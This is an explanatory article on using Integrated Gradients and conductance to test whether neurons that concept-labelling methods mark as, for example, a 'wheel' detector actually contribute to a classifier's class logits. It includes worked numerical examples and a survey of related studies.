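# Integrated Gradients as a check on neuron-concept scores in image classifiers

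## Concept scores for neurons and the question they leave open

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture a class, such as "car", "zebra" or "fire engine", from a fixed list. Most are neural networks, which consist of many small computing units called neurons. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside such networks, have built methods that score each neuron for human concepts like "wheel" or "fur". A high score shows that the neuron tends to be active when the concept is in the picture, but not whether the classifier uses the neuron to choose a class. One way to investigate this is Integrated Gradients (IG), a method that divides a class score among the neurons of a layer.

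### From picture to class score

Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the output of the previous one as its input. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) describes a neuron as two parts, a weighted sum of its inputs and an activation function that turns the sum into an output. A common activation function replaces negative sums with zero. A neuron's output for a given image is called its activation. An algorithm sets the weights during training by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the network's errors on labelled images.

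Most work on concept scores concerns convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. This produces a grid of numbers, called an activation map, with high values where the pattern those weights detect occurs. Researchers usually count the whole grid, also called a channel, as one neuron. When they need a single number per image, they often average the map.

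The last step in many classifiers is a linear layer. The network averages each map in the last convolutional layer, which leaves a list of activations a₁, a₂, … aₙ, and then computes for every class c

z_c = b_c + w_c1·a₁ + w_c2·a₂ + … + w_cn·aₙ

where the w's are weights and b_c is a constant. The number z_c is the logit, the raw score for the class before the network converts scores into probabilities. The class with the largest logit wins.

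A gradient measures how fast the logit changes when one activation changes by a tiny amount and the others in its layer stay fixed. If raising an activation from 2.00 to 2.01 lifts the "car" logit by 0.03, the gradient is 3. The gradient for a neuron that feeds the final linear layer is the weight connecting it to the logit. For neurons further back, the gradient depends on the layers in between and varies from image to image.

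### Network Dissection

Automatic concept scoring for vision networks goes back to *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017). They assembled Broden, a collection of images in which annotators had marked objects, parts, materials and other concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. Their method treats each neuron's activation as an outline of one of these concepts and measures how well it matches the annotators' marks.

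For each neuron, the method finds the activation level that only 0.5 percent of values exceed across all positions in all images. It then enlarges the activation map to the size of the image and keeps the region above that level. Finally, it computes the intersection over union (IoU) of this region and the one annotators marked, which is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover together.

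Here is an invented map of 16 cells, already enlarged, for a picture with one wheel. The bold cells are the ones an annotator marked as "wheel".

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Row 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Row 3 | 0.2 | **2.8** | **3.1** | 2.2 |
| Row 4 | 0.1 | **0.7** | **2.6** | 0.5 |

Suppose the threshold is 2.0. Five cells exceed it, and the wheel covers four. The two sets share three cells (2.8, 3.1 and 2.6) and together cover six, so the IoU for this picture is 3/6, or 0.5.

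The published score sums the overlaps and the unions over all the pictures before dividing. If we add a picture of a kitchen with a round clock and no wheel, and the neuron exceeds the threshold in four cells, the overlap doesn't change and the union grows by four. If we add a picture with a three-cell wheel where the neuron doesn't exceed the threshold anywhere, the union grows by another three. False alarms and misses both lower the pooled IoU, which here is 3/(6 + 4 + 3), or about 0.23.

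Bau and colleagues call a neuron a detector for a concept if its IoU is above 0.04, and if several concepts pass, they label the neuron with the highest-scoring one. Freiesleben finds this threshold surprisingly low and notes that even the best examples in the paper reach only about 0.3. The low scores are partly a result of the method. If a concept covers 5 percent of the pixels and the neuron's region covers only 0.5 percent, the IoU can't exceed 0.1, even if the region lies entirely inside the concept. Human raters still accepted 71 percent of the labels that Network Dissection gave to interpretable neurons in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, compared with 91 percent of the descriptions that people had written.

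### Later scores

Marking pixels is slow and expensive, and a neuron can only get a label that is in the annotated set. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) avoids both problems by using CLIP, a model that places pictures and phrases in a common space so that a program can measure how well they match. The method computes the match between every picture in a probing set and every phrase in a word list, by default the 20,000 most common English words. It also records the neuron's average activation on each picture, then picks the phrase whose pattern of matches is most similar to the pattern of activations. Nobody has to label the pictures, but the result depends on which pictures are used and how good CLIP is.

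*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) introduces INVERT, which requires labels for which pictures contain the concept but not for where it appears in them. INVERT scores a neuron by the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen picture with the concept activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen picture without it. Suppose three pictures with wheels give activations of 5, 4 and 1, and two without wheels give 3 and 0.5. The picture with wheels has the higher activation in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. The AUC is 1 if the neuron separates the two groups perfectly and 0.5 if it does no better than chance.

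INVERT can also combine concepts with "and", "or" and "not", and there is a trade-off between precision and breadth. One neuron in ResNet-18, a convolutional classifier with 18 layers, scores 0.96 for "recreational vehicle or trailer truck or garbage truck". The same neuron scores 0.82 for a much broader description built from public transport and motor vehicles but excluding cars. Which description counts as the neuron's concept is partly up to the person running the method.

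Class selectivity is computed from the image classes rather than from concepts. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) take a neuron's highest average activation for any class, subtract its average over all other classes, and divide by the sum of the two. A neuron that averages 3 on cars and 1 on everything else scores (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. The index runs from 0, for a neuron with the same average on every class, to 1, for a neuron that is active on a single class. They note that a neuron that carries a little information about many classes gets a low score. Neurons in the output layer are class-selective by definition, so Leavitt and Morcos (2020) left that layer out of their analysis in *Selectivity considered harmful*.

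Unlike these measures, the Machine Interpretability Score rates how understandable a neuron is without naming a concept, so even a neuron with a near-perfect score has no label to compare with a class. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, NeurIPS 2024) bases the score on a test for people. Participants look at pictures that activate a neuron strongly and pictures that activate it weakly, then guess which of two new pictures activates it more. The paper replaces the participants with an image-similarity model and averages the model's probability of a right answer over 20 rounds. The score tracks human performance well (a correlation of 0.80 across neurons), and the team computed it for more than 70 million neurons in 835 models.

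### What researchers still use

Researchers still use the older labelling methods as points of comparison. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) tested a new method, in which a language model proposes and refines concepts, against CLIP-Dissect and INVERT. For ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the labels from LINE reached an average AUC of 0.97, those from INVERT 0.88 and those from CLIP-Dissect 0.87. They credit Network Dissection as the pioneer but did not include it in the comparison. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) includes both Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect in a comparison across ResNet-50 and two newer architectures.

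How far such comparisons can be trusted depends on the metric. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 metrics with two simple checks. One check deletes half of a concept's labels at random, and the other adds labels that don't belong. A sound metric's score should drop in both cases. IoU and correlation passed, while AUC failed. AUC can miss deleted labels when a concept is rare. If the concept is wheels, for example, the wheel pictures that lost their label are mixed in with thousands of pictures without wheels, so they barely affect the score, and those that kept it still outrank nearly everything. A concept label can therefore get a high AUC even when it is much too narrow. LINE's labels also did best on ResNet-50 by correlation, however, so its lead there doesn't depend on AUC alone.

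### Three claims about a "wheel" neuron

Suppose one of these methods has given a neuron the label "wheel", with a good score. A reader could take that to mean any of three things:

- The neuron responds to wheels.
- The neuron contributes to the class "car", so that its activation raises the "car" logit.
- Wheels are the reason for the class, meaning that the classifier calls the picture a car because there are wheels in it.

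Concept scores are evidence only for the response claim. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng state that explanations of this kind approximate the function from the input to the neuron's activation. The calculation uses nothing after the neuron. Replacing every weight in the final linear layer with a random number would wreck the classifier but leave the IoU, AUC and class selectivity of every neuron before that layer unchanged.

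For example, the "wheel" neuron might sit just before the final linear layer and have an activation of 4.0 on a photograph of a car. If its weight is 0.9 for the class "bicycle" and 0.01 for "car", it adds 3.6 to the "bicycle" logit and only 0.04 to the "car" logit. The "car" logit might still be 12 because of neurons that respond to windscreens and headlights. The "wheel" neuron responds to the car's wheels, but the classifier barely uses it to classify the picture as a car. Training could easily produce such weights, because wheels make up most of what is visible of a bicycle but do little to distinguish a car from a van or a bus.

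Bau and colleagues also say in their first paper that their measure does not gauge how well a representation separates the classes. They applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new unit was a blend of all the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent. But if the network's next step undoes the rotation, its outputs are exactly the same as before, so a layer can lose most of its concept detectors without changing the classifier's decisions. This result is about a whole layer, and it leaves open whether a particular "wheel" neuron in the original network matters for a particular class.

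The contribution claim can also be true when the claim about reasons is false. If the neuron's weight for "car" were 1.0, it would add 4.0 to the logit. But with a pooled IoU of 0.23, much of its activation lies outside the marked wheels. If dark round shapes or patches of asphalt also activate the neuron, some of that 4.0 may have nothing to do with wheels. Testing this would require changing the wheels in the image and measuring how the logit changes.

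A near-zero contribution from a wheel neuron does not show that wheels are irrelevant to the class, because several neurons often share a concept and the wheels of a car may affect the logit through another neuron. In one ResNet, Freiesleben counts up to 37 neurons that Network Dissection links to "airplane".

Freiesleben sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must be active when the concept is present, and removing or manipulating it must change the role that the concept plays in the prediction. He argues that Network Dissection tests only the first condition. In their survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) find the same divide in the literature between methods that compare activations with concepts and methods that look for causal relationships. They also describe a study that combines the two kinds of evidence.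 Dai and colleagues used IG to find neurons in the language model BERT that contribute to recalling a fact, then suppressed or doubled those neurons' activations to see whether the model's accuracy changed.

For a neuron just before the final linear layer, the contribution to a logit is the neuron's activation multiplied by its weight, as in the example above. A neuron further back has no such single weight, because its effect on the logit passes through later layers that may amplify it, cancel it or discard it. IG handles this case by adding up gradients as the activations move from a baseline, a reference state that stands for "nothing present", to their values on the actual picture. The attribution check applies IG to neurons that already have a concept label. For example, it measures how much of the "car" logit for a picture of a car comes through the neuron labelled "wheel", and whether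 that is more than comes through the other neurons in the same layer.

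## How Integrated Gradients measures a neuron's contribution to a class

The quickest estimate of what a neuron adds to a logit is its activation multiplied by its gradient. This can be badly wrong for a neuron that doesn't feed the final linear layer directly, because the gradient only describes how the logit responds near the neuron's current activation, and the response may be quite different at lower values. IG also takes the response at those lower values into account.

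### Why a single gradient is not enough

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, show the problem with a toy network. An input x feeds a neuron y = 2x, which determines the output z. As x goes from its baseline of 0 to its actual value of 1, y rises from 0 to 2. They define z as max(y, 1), but this must be a slip, because z would then be 2 at the actual input and its gradient with respect to y would be 1. They describe an output that stays at 1 with a gradient of 0, which fits z = min(y, 1), since that function equals y until y reaches 1 and is constant afterward.

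With min, z goes from 0 to 1, and y accounts for the whole change because it is the network's only neuron. But the curve is flat at y = 2, so the gradient there is 0 and activation times gradient is 2 × 0 = 0. Researchers call it saturation when the output depends on a neuron but the gradient at the actual input is zero.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, write the same curve as 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU is the activation function that replaces negative inputs with zero. The output of a single ReLU has no upper limit, but two in sequence can create one. In a car classifier, a "wheel" neuron might feed a later neuron that has already reached such a limit. A small change in the "wheel" neuron's activation would then have no effect on the "car" logit, even if reducing that activation to zero would change the logit.

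### The formula

Sundararajan and colleagues introduced IG to divide a classifier's output among the pixels of a picture. The attribution of pixel i is

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i] dα

F is the output to explain, such as the "car" logit. The picture is x, and x_i is the value of one pixel. The baseline x′ is usually a black image. The expression x′ + α(x − x′) blends the two images. At α = 0 it is the black image, at α = 0.3 the picture at 30 percent of its brightness, and at α = 1 the picture itself. The integral adds up the pixel's gradient over all these blends, and because α runs from 0 to 1, the result is the average gradient. The attribution is this average multiplied by the factor in front, which is the difference between the pixel's value and its baseline value.

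The same calculation works for the neuron in the toy network. As y goes from 0 to 2, the gradient of min(y, 1) is 1 for the first half of the way and 0 for the second half. The average is 0.5, and 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is the whole change in z. (The printed version with max also gives 1, so the slip doesn't affect what Dhamdhere and colleagues conclude about IG.)

Activation times gradient can also be too large. Dhamdhere and colleagues try to show this with the function max(y − 1, 0), which is zero up to y = 1 and then rises with slope 1. They put the input just below 1, where the gradient is 0 and the product is correct, but the product is too large just above 1. At y = 1.1, the output is 0.1, while activation times gradient is 1.1 × 1 = 1.1, or 11 times the output. The average gradient between 0 and 1.1 is 1/11, so IG gives the correct value, 1.1 × 1/11 = 0.1.

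The attributions of all the pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′), the output for the picture minus the output for the baseline, a property called completeness. With one variable, this is the fundamental theorem of calculus, where adding up a curve's slopes over small steps gives its total rise. With many pixels, each pixel contributes its gradient times its change in value at every small step from the black image to the picture. These contributions add up to the total change in output, and a pixel's attribution is the sum of its own contributions. If the "car" logit is 12 for the photograph and 0.5 for the black image, the attributions add up to 11.5. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, because the attributions then add up to nearly the whole output.

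Computers approximate the integral by averaging the gradients over a limited number of blends. With five evenly spaced steps, the gradients in the toy network are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the attribution is 0.8 instead of the exact value, 1. With 25 steps it is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues find that between 20 and 300 steps are usually enough to approximate the integral within 5 percent. They advise users to compare the sum of the attributions with F(x) − F(x′) and to add steps if the two don't match. For a translation model whose output was far from linear, they needed between 100 and 1,000 steps.

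### Conductance

A pixel affects the logit by changing neurons. If every signal from the picture has to pass through a certain layer, the chain rule splits the pixel's gradient into one term for each neuron y_j in that layer:

∂F/∂x_i = Σ_j (∂F/∂y_j) · (∂y_j/∂x_i)

Dhamdhere and colleagues insert this into the IG formula. The part of pixel i's attribution that passes through a neuron y is then

Cond_i(y) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) · (∂y/∂x_i) dα

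This quantity is called conductance. A neuron's total conductance, summed over all the pixels, is its contribution to the output. The total conductances of the neurons in a layer also add up to F(x) − F(x′), so each layer accounts for the whole change in output. In a ResNet, shortcut connections let signals skip some layers, so this holds at the end of a block, where the shortcut has rejoined the main route, but not for a layer inside the block.

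A neuron contributes to the class only if its activation changes with the picture (∂y/∂x_i) and the logit changes with its activation (∂F/∂y). The product inside the integral contains both derivatives. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) calls the first the receptive field and the second the projective field, terms borrowed from neuroscience. Concept scores describe only the receptive field.

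The sign of a neuron's contribution also matters, because an activation after a ReLU is never negative but can still lower a logit. Melander and colleagues point out that a highly active neuron may be inhibiting the output, which can't be determined from activations alone. An earlier measure called internal influence can also get the sign wrong, because it averages the gradient without multiplying by the change in the neuron's value. Dhamdhere and colleagues give the example of a neuron y = −x whose value goes straight to the output. When x rises from 0 to 1, the output falls from 0 to −1. The average gradient of the output with respect to y is +1. Multiplying it by the change in y, −1, gives a conductance of −1, which matches the change in the output.

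### Neuron Integrated Gradients

Conductance was originally slow to compute, so Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one of their tests to 100 images. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) proved in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* that it can be calculated without going through the pixels one by one.

Their proof uses the fact that every pixel moves at a constant rate as α goes from 0 to 1, so x_i − x′_i is the same as dx_i/dα. After this substitution, the sum over pixels inside the integral is

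Σ_i (∂y/∂x_i) · (dx_i/dα) = dy/dα

By the chain rule, the effects of all the pixels on the neuron add up to the neuron's own rate of change. The total conductance is therefore

Cond(y) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) · (dy/dα) dα

The formula no longer includes the individual pixels. It is now path Integrated Gradients computed on the hidden layer. Path Integrated Gradients is a general version of IG in which the path from the baseline to the actual values doesn't have to be straight.

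Shrikumar and colleagues call the practical method Neuron Integrated Gradients. A program feeds the classifier a series of blends, from the black image to the actual picture. At each blend, it records the neuron's activation and gradient, then multiplies the gradient by the change in activation since the previous blend. The sum of these products is the neuron's contribution. If a neuron's activation goes from 0 to 0.5, 1.5 and 2.0 over three steps, and its gradients at those steps are 0.4, 0.2 and 0, its contribution is 0.5 × 0.4 + 1.0 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4. In practice, the method needs many more steps, such as 100, but the arithmetic is the same.

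In a test on a small classifier of handwritten digits, the method took 564 seconds with 10 steps and 1,083 with 100. DeepLIFT, an attribution method that needs no integral, took about 15 seconds. But DeepLIFT can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function, whereas Neuron Integrated Gradients gives the same scores as long as the neurons in question are the same.

### A straight line in activation space

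Many researchers use a simpler version that moves a layer's activations, instead of the pixels, in a straight line from a baseline to their actual values. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) do this in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* to find the neurons behind a prediction before describing them in words. They set every activation in the baseline to zero, take 100 steps and use the class logit as the output. For each image, they keep the six neurons with the highest scores.

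This differs from conductance because a straight line from the black image to the picture is usually a curve in activation space, as neurons switch on at different points along the line. A small example shows how much this can matter. The picture is a single pixel that goes from 0 to 2. Neuron A always equals the pixel, while neuron B is 0 until the pixel reaches 1 and then rises at the same rate. On the actual picture, A is 2 and B is 1. The output is A + B − 1, or 0 if that is negative, so it rises from 0 to 2.

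| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation on the actual picture | 2 | 1 | |
| Contribution along the pixel path (conductance) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Contribution along a straight activation path | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 |

On the pixel path, the output stays at 0 until the pixel reaches 1, by which point A has risen halfway to its final value without affecting the output. After that, both gradients are 1 and both neurons rise by 1, so each contributes 1. On the straight activation path, A and B rise together, with A always twice B. The output starts to rise a third of the way along, and both gradients are 1 for the remaining two thirds, so A contributes 2 × ⅔ and B contributes 1 × ⅔.

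Both results are complete, so completeness is no reason to prefer one. The pixel path only includes states that the network reaches on dimmed versions of the picture, while the straight path includes combinations that no pixel value produces, such as A = 1 and B = 0.5. But the straight path is easy to program and only requires the part of the network after the chosen layer.

The straight path is also convenient for tracing connections between neurons. *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) scales the activations of one layer up from zero and measures the effect on a neuron in the next layer, summing this effect over all positions and over the image patches that activate that neuron most. It repeats this layer by layer. Only the last link, which ends at the class logit, measures a contribution to the class. A "wheel" neuron four layers earlier may have a strong link to a neuron in the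 next layer and still have little effect on the "car" logit.

Researchers use the method similarly on language models. *Truth Neurons* (2025) describes a neuron's attribution as the change in a predicted probability while the neuron's activation gradually moves from its baseline to its actual value.

### Neurons before a linear final layer

The choice of path makes no difference for neurons that feed the final linear layer. There, the gradient is always the weight w_cj, and IG multiplies it by the distance from the baseline a′_j:

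attribution of neuron j to class c = w_cj · (a_j − a′_j)

With a baseline of zero, a neuron's attribution is w_cj · a_j, its activation times its class weight. The attributions of all the neurons add up to the logit minus the constant b_c. With a black image as the baseline, the attribution also depends on the neuron's activation on that image. If a neuron with a weight of 0.9 has an activation of 4.0 on the photograph and 1.0 on the black image, it contributes 2.7 instead of 3.6.

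A neuron's attribution is the same whether a program treats the neuron as one averaged activation or as a whole map. In a map of 7 by 7 cells, averaging gives each cell a weight of w_cj/49, so the attributions of the 49 cells add up to w_cj times the average activation.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) prove in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that these scores are optimal by three measures. Their concepts are directions in activation space, which may combine many neurons, but the proof also covers the simplest case, a single neuron. The first measure is how fast the logit falls as concepts are removed in order of importance. The second is how fast it rises as they are added back in that order, starting from none. The third is the correlation between the drop in the logit when a random group of concepts is removed and the sum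 of the group's scores.

For single neurons just before a linear layer, setting a group of activations to zero lowers the logit by exactly the sum of their w_cj · a_j. Scores equal to w_cj · a_j therefore predict every such drop perfectly, so the correlation is 1. Removing the neurons in descending order of these scores also lowers the logit as much as possible at every step. A plain gradient scores neurons by weight alone, so it could rank a neuron with a large weight and zero activation first, even though removing that neuron would change nothing.

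The formula for IG in the appendix should not include the factor of one half, because the average of a constant gradient is the constant itself. The factor would break completeness, but it doesn't change the ranking of neurons, so the theorems still hold.

Multiplying gradient by activation, removing one neuron at a time, and RISE, which applies random masks, all share the guarantee, so the theorems give no reason to prefer IG to the simple multiplication in this layer. As Fel and colleagues stress, the theorems don't extend to earlier layers, because the proof relies on the output being linear. IG is only worth the extra computation in those earlier layers, where the simpler methods can disagree with it and the theorems don't establish which of them is right.

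### Setting up the attribution check

Researchers should finalize each neuron's concept label and the threshold for a high concept score before computing any attributions. Otherwise, they may be tempted to choose a label that suits a car for a neuron with a large attribution for "car".

The researcher then writes down which classes should use each concept. For "wheel", the list might include "car", "truck" and "bicycle", but not "zebra". A layer with 500 neurons in a classifier with 1,000 classes gives 500,000 neuron-class pairs, so someone who searches through them without a list made beforehand is almost certain to find a "wheel" neuron with a large attribution for some vehicle, even if the labels are meaningless.

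The test pictures should be new to both the classifier and the method that produced the concept scores. Otherwise a quirk of one image set, such as a car company's logo in many of the photographs, could raise both the concept score and the Integrated Gradients score. It also helps to report results separately for correctly and wrongly classified pictures, because a "wheel" neuron may contribute most to the "car" class on pictures of trucks that the classifier mistakes for cars.

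### Choosing the target, baseline and path

The target is the output that IG divides up. Dhamdhere and colleagues use the logit of the classifier's top-ranked class, as do Melander and colleagues in most of their analyses. This suits a study of the classifier's decisions, but the top class can change from picture to picture. A test of a claim about "car" has to use the "car" logit as the target for every picture, including those the classifier gets wrong.

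IG can also be applied to a class's probability, but probabilities saturate. If "car" has a logit six points above that of its only rival, its probability is 0.998, and raising the logit by one more point adds less than 0.002. IG can still recover the contributions from earlier on the path, where the probability was rising, but most of the change may happen over a short stretch, and approximating the integral there takes many steps. Shrikumar and colleagues chose logits over probabilities because of saturation.

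A logit has its own weakness because it ignores the competing classes. A neuron that adds 2 to every logit has a large attribution for "car" but changes no probability. Shrikumar and colleagues correct for this by subtracting a neuron's average contribution across all classes from its contribution to each one. The difference between the "car" and "truck" logits is a more direct target for explaining why the classifier chose "car" over "truck". IG is linear, so a neuron's attribution to this difference is its attribution to "car" minus its attribution to "truck".

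The baseline and the path also have to be fixed in advance, because the attributions depend on both. The usual choice is either a black image with a path through pixel space or zero activations with a straight line.

### Adding up the contributions

For a convolutional layer, IG gives a separate value for each position in a neuron's activation map. Melander and colleagues added these values to get one number per neuron for each image. They did this for selected blocks of ResNet-50, using the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. They used 10 steps, fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, which makes the completeness test more important.

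Keeping a neuron's positive and negative values separate is useful because they can cancel when summed. A neuron could contribute +0.9 in one part of a picture and −0.8 in another, and the sum of 0.1 would make it look unimportant. Melander and colleagues found that in early layers of ResNet-50, neurons with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones. This link weakened in later layers, so a single sum is less misleading there.

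The next step is to average the neuron's contribution over the pictures of a class. The average should keep its sign. The spread also matters, because an average of 0.2 could come from a neuron that adds 0.2 to the car score for every car picture, or from one that adds 2.0 for one car picture in ten and nothing for the rest.

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested whether class-average scores identify informative neurons. They chose four sets of five ImageNet classes and used about 30 pictures per class to find the neurons with the highest average scores. They then trained a simple linear classifier on only those neurons and tested it on about 20 further pictures per class. Across the four sets, accuracy with five neurons was 69 percent for conductance, 57 percent for activation times gradient and 47 percent for activation alone. With 20 neurons, it rose to 88, 84 and 60 percent. Conductance clearly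 finds neurons that distinguish the classes, especially when only a few are chosen. But because the test trains a new classifier, it doesn't show directly that the original classifier relies on those neurons.

For each picture, the attributions of all the neurons in the layer should add up to the target's value minus its value at the baseline. A gap of more than about 5 percent suggests that there are too few steps or that some signals bypass the layer. Passing this test only means that the arithmetic is right, since the two paths in the earlier example both pass it but give different attributions.

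### Comparing with other neurons and classes

An attribution of 0.2 is hard to interpret without a comparison. Active neurons tend to have larger attributions than less active ones because their activations move further from the baseline. A neuron labeled "wheel" is likely to be active on pictures of cars, so its attribution may be above the layer's average even if it has no special role in classifying cars. It is fairer to compare it with neurons in the same layer that are about as active on the same pictures but have labels unrelated to cars.

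The layer's average is also a low standard for comparison. Melander and colleagues found that contributions were concentrated in fewer neurons than activations were in every part of ResNet-50 they examined, and that this concentration increased with depth. They conclude that only a small share of the neurons matters for any one decision. Most neurons with any given label should therefore have small attributions, and a few large attributions will dominate an average.

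Comparing a neuron's contribution across classes shows whether it is specific to one of them. Dhamdhere and colleagues found neurons in GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, with high conductance for pictures from several different classes. One highlighted glare and another red areas. Such neurons are useful to the classifier, but a high attribution for "car" would be weak evidence that the neuron responds to cars in particular. A neuron can also contribute to classes that look alike. One neuron that they had selected for "meerkat" also had high conductance for a picture of a titi, a small monkey.

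### A worked example

Consider a classifier with only three neurons before its final linear layer. The baseline is zero, and the constant b_c is zero for every class. On a photograph of a car, the neurons have these values:

| Neuron | Activation | Weight for "car" | Contribution to "car" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wheel" | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| "Road" | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| "Window" | 1.0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
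| Sum | | | 1.3 |

The contributions are complete because they add up to the "car" logit, 1.3. The "wheel" neuron contributes 0.2, or about 15 percent. It is twice as active as the "window" neuron, but its contribution is only half as large in magnitude. The "road" neuron contributes by far the most, which suggests that the classifier recognises this car mainly by the road under it.

Percentages can be misleading when contributions have different signs. The "road" neuron supplies 115 percent of the logit and the "window" neuron −31 percent. If the positive and negative contributions nearly cancelled, the logit would be close to zero and the percentages would be very large. Cao and colleagues avoid this by dividing each contribution by the sum of the absolute values when they calculate the strength of their links. Here that sum is 2.1, and the "wheel" neuron's share falls to just under 10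 percent.

Suppose the "wheel" neuron's weight for "truck" is 0.3. The neuron then adds 0.6 to the "truck" logit and 0.2 to the "car" logit, so it favours "truck" by 0.4. If the target is the "car" logit, the neuron counts as weak evidence for a car. If the target is the "car" logit minus the "truck" logit, the same neuron on the same photograph counts as evidence against a car. Both results are correct, because the second target also includes the neuron's effect on the "truck" logit.

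To complete the check, a researcher would repeat this for many photographs of cars and for a matched neuron, meaning one that is equally active. If the matched neuron were labelled "fence" and had an activation of 2.1 and a weight of 0.1, it would contribute 0.21 to "car". The "wheel" neuron would then contribute no more to the class than the matched neuron, and the prediction that "car" makes special use of the "wheel" neuron would have failed.

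### Reading scores and attributions together

A high concept score supports the claim that the neuron responds to wheels, and a high attribution supports the claim that it contributes to "car", but together they don't support the claim that wheels are the reason for the class. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2026) applies Neuron Integrated Gradients to models that rank texts and lists the same limitation, that the method measures a neuron's importance but not its role. In the attribution check, only the concept label can provide information about the role.

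If the concept score is high and the attribution is low, the neuron detects the concept but the classifier makes little use of it for this class. Fel and colleagues describe a St Bernard on a lawn, where grass may be an important part of the network's activations without being needed to recognise the dog. In a similar case from Yamauchi and colleagues, an older method that describes the whole picture explained the class "cat" with the word "cushions". If the attribution is strongly negative, the classifier uses the neuron as evidence against the class, as with the "window" neuron in the example.

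When the concept score is low and the attribution is high, the neuron matters for the class, but the label is a poor description of what it responds to. The right concept may be missing from the list. A list of objects and their parts, for instance, would have no good label for the neuron that highlights glare. The neuron may also be polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated concepts, so no single concept fits it well.

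A low concept score and a low attribution give no reason to link the neuron with the concept or the class. Several neurons can share a concept, so it makes sense to add up the attributions of all the neurons labelled "wheel" as well as looking at each one. Ten neurons that contribute 0.05 each would look negligible individually, but together they would add 0.5 to the logit.

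## Studies that compare concept labels with neuron contributions

If concept scores are a good guide to contributions, the neurons with the highest "wheel" scores should usually be among those that add most to the "car" logit. The direct way to test this is to compute a concept score and an IG attribution for every neuron in a layer of a trained classifier and measure how strongly the two correlate. No published study appears to have done this for an image classifier. Some researchers compute both numbers for the same neurons but don't compare them. Others compare concept scores with something else, such as the classifier's accuracy. Cao and colleagues compare their IG-like scores with the effect of removing neurons, rather than with concept scores, and report a strong correlation.

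### The nearest comparisons

*CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) describes WWW, a labelling method that gives each neuron a concept score and a score for its contribution to the prediction. WWW uses CLIP to find concepts that match the pictures on which the neuron is most active. It estimates the contribution with an approximate Shapley value, the average change in the output when the neuron joins a random group of other neurons. The procedure doesn't test whether neurons with better labels contribute more.

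Kuroki and Yamasaki also show that such a test could go wrong because the neuron with the highest score for a concept in ResNet-50 isn't always the one that fits it best. The better of the top two candidates can change from image to image. Their method therefore represents a concept as a weighted blend of many activation maps. It measures the concept's contribution by masking the most important channels one by one and recording how far the class probability falls.

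The missing plot of interpretability against importance exists for graph neural networks, which classify structures made of linked points, such as molecules. *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis* (Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) defines a neuron's interpretability as the score of its best-matching concept, and its importance as how much its contributions to the logits vary. Across ten models trained on each dataset, the most important neurons were near the middle of the interpretability range, at about 0.5. Interpretability and importance weren't negatively correlated, but the neurons with the highest-scoring labels weren't the most important. This may not hold for images, where the concepts and networks are different.

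Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, compare whole datasets. Earlier work had shown that classifiers of farm images can often recognise the class from a patch that is mostly background. Dalal et al. tested 48,013 pairs of a neuron and a visual property, such as a type of texture, on new images, and 27.4 percent passed. Datasets with stronger reliance on the background did not consistently have higher pass rates. Cassava, where reliance is high, had the lowest rate (19.2 percent), and Sugarcane, where it is moderate, had the highest (40.5 percent).

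Five datasets are too few to establish a trend, and the study doesn't measure any neuron's contribution. The study also found that 40.2 percent of pairs passed in middle layers and 12.0 percent in deep ones. This drop would be expected if the descriptions cover only simple properties like edges and texture, so it doesn't show that neurons close to the decision are hard to describe in general.

### Overlap scores and accuracy

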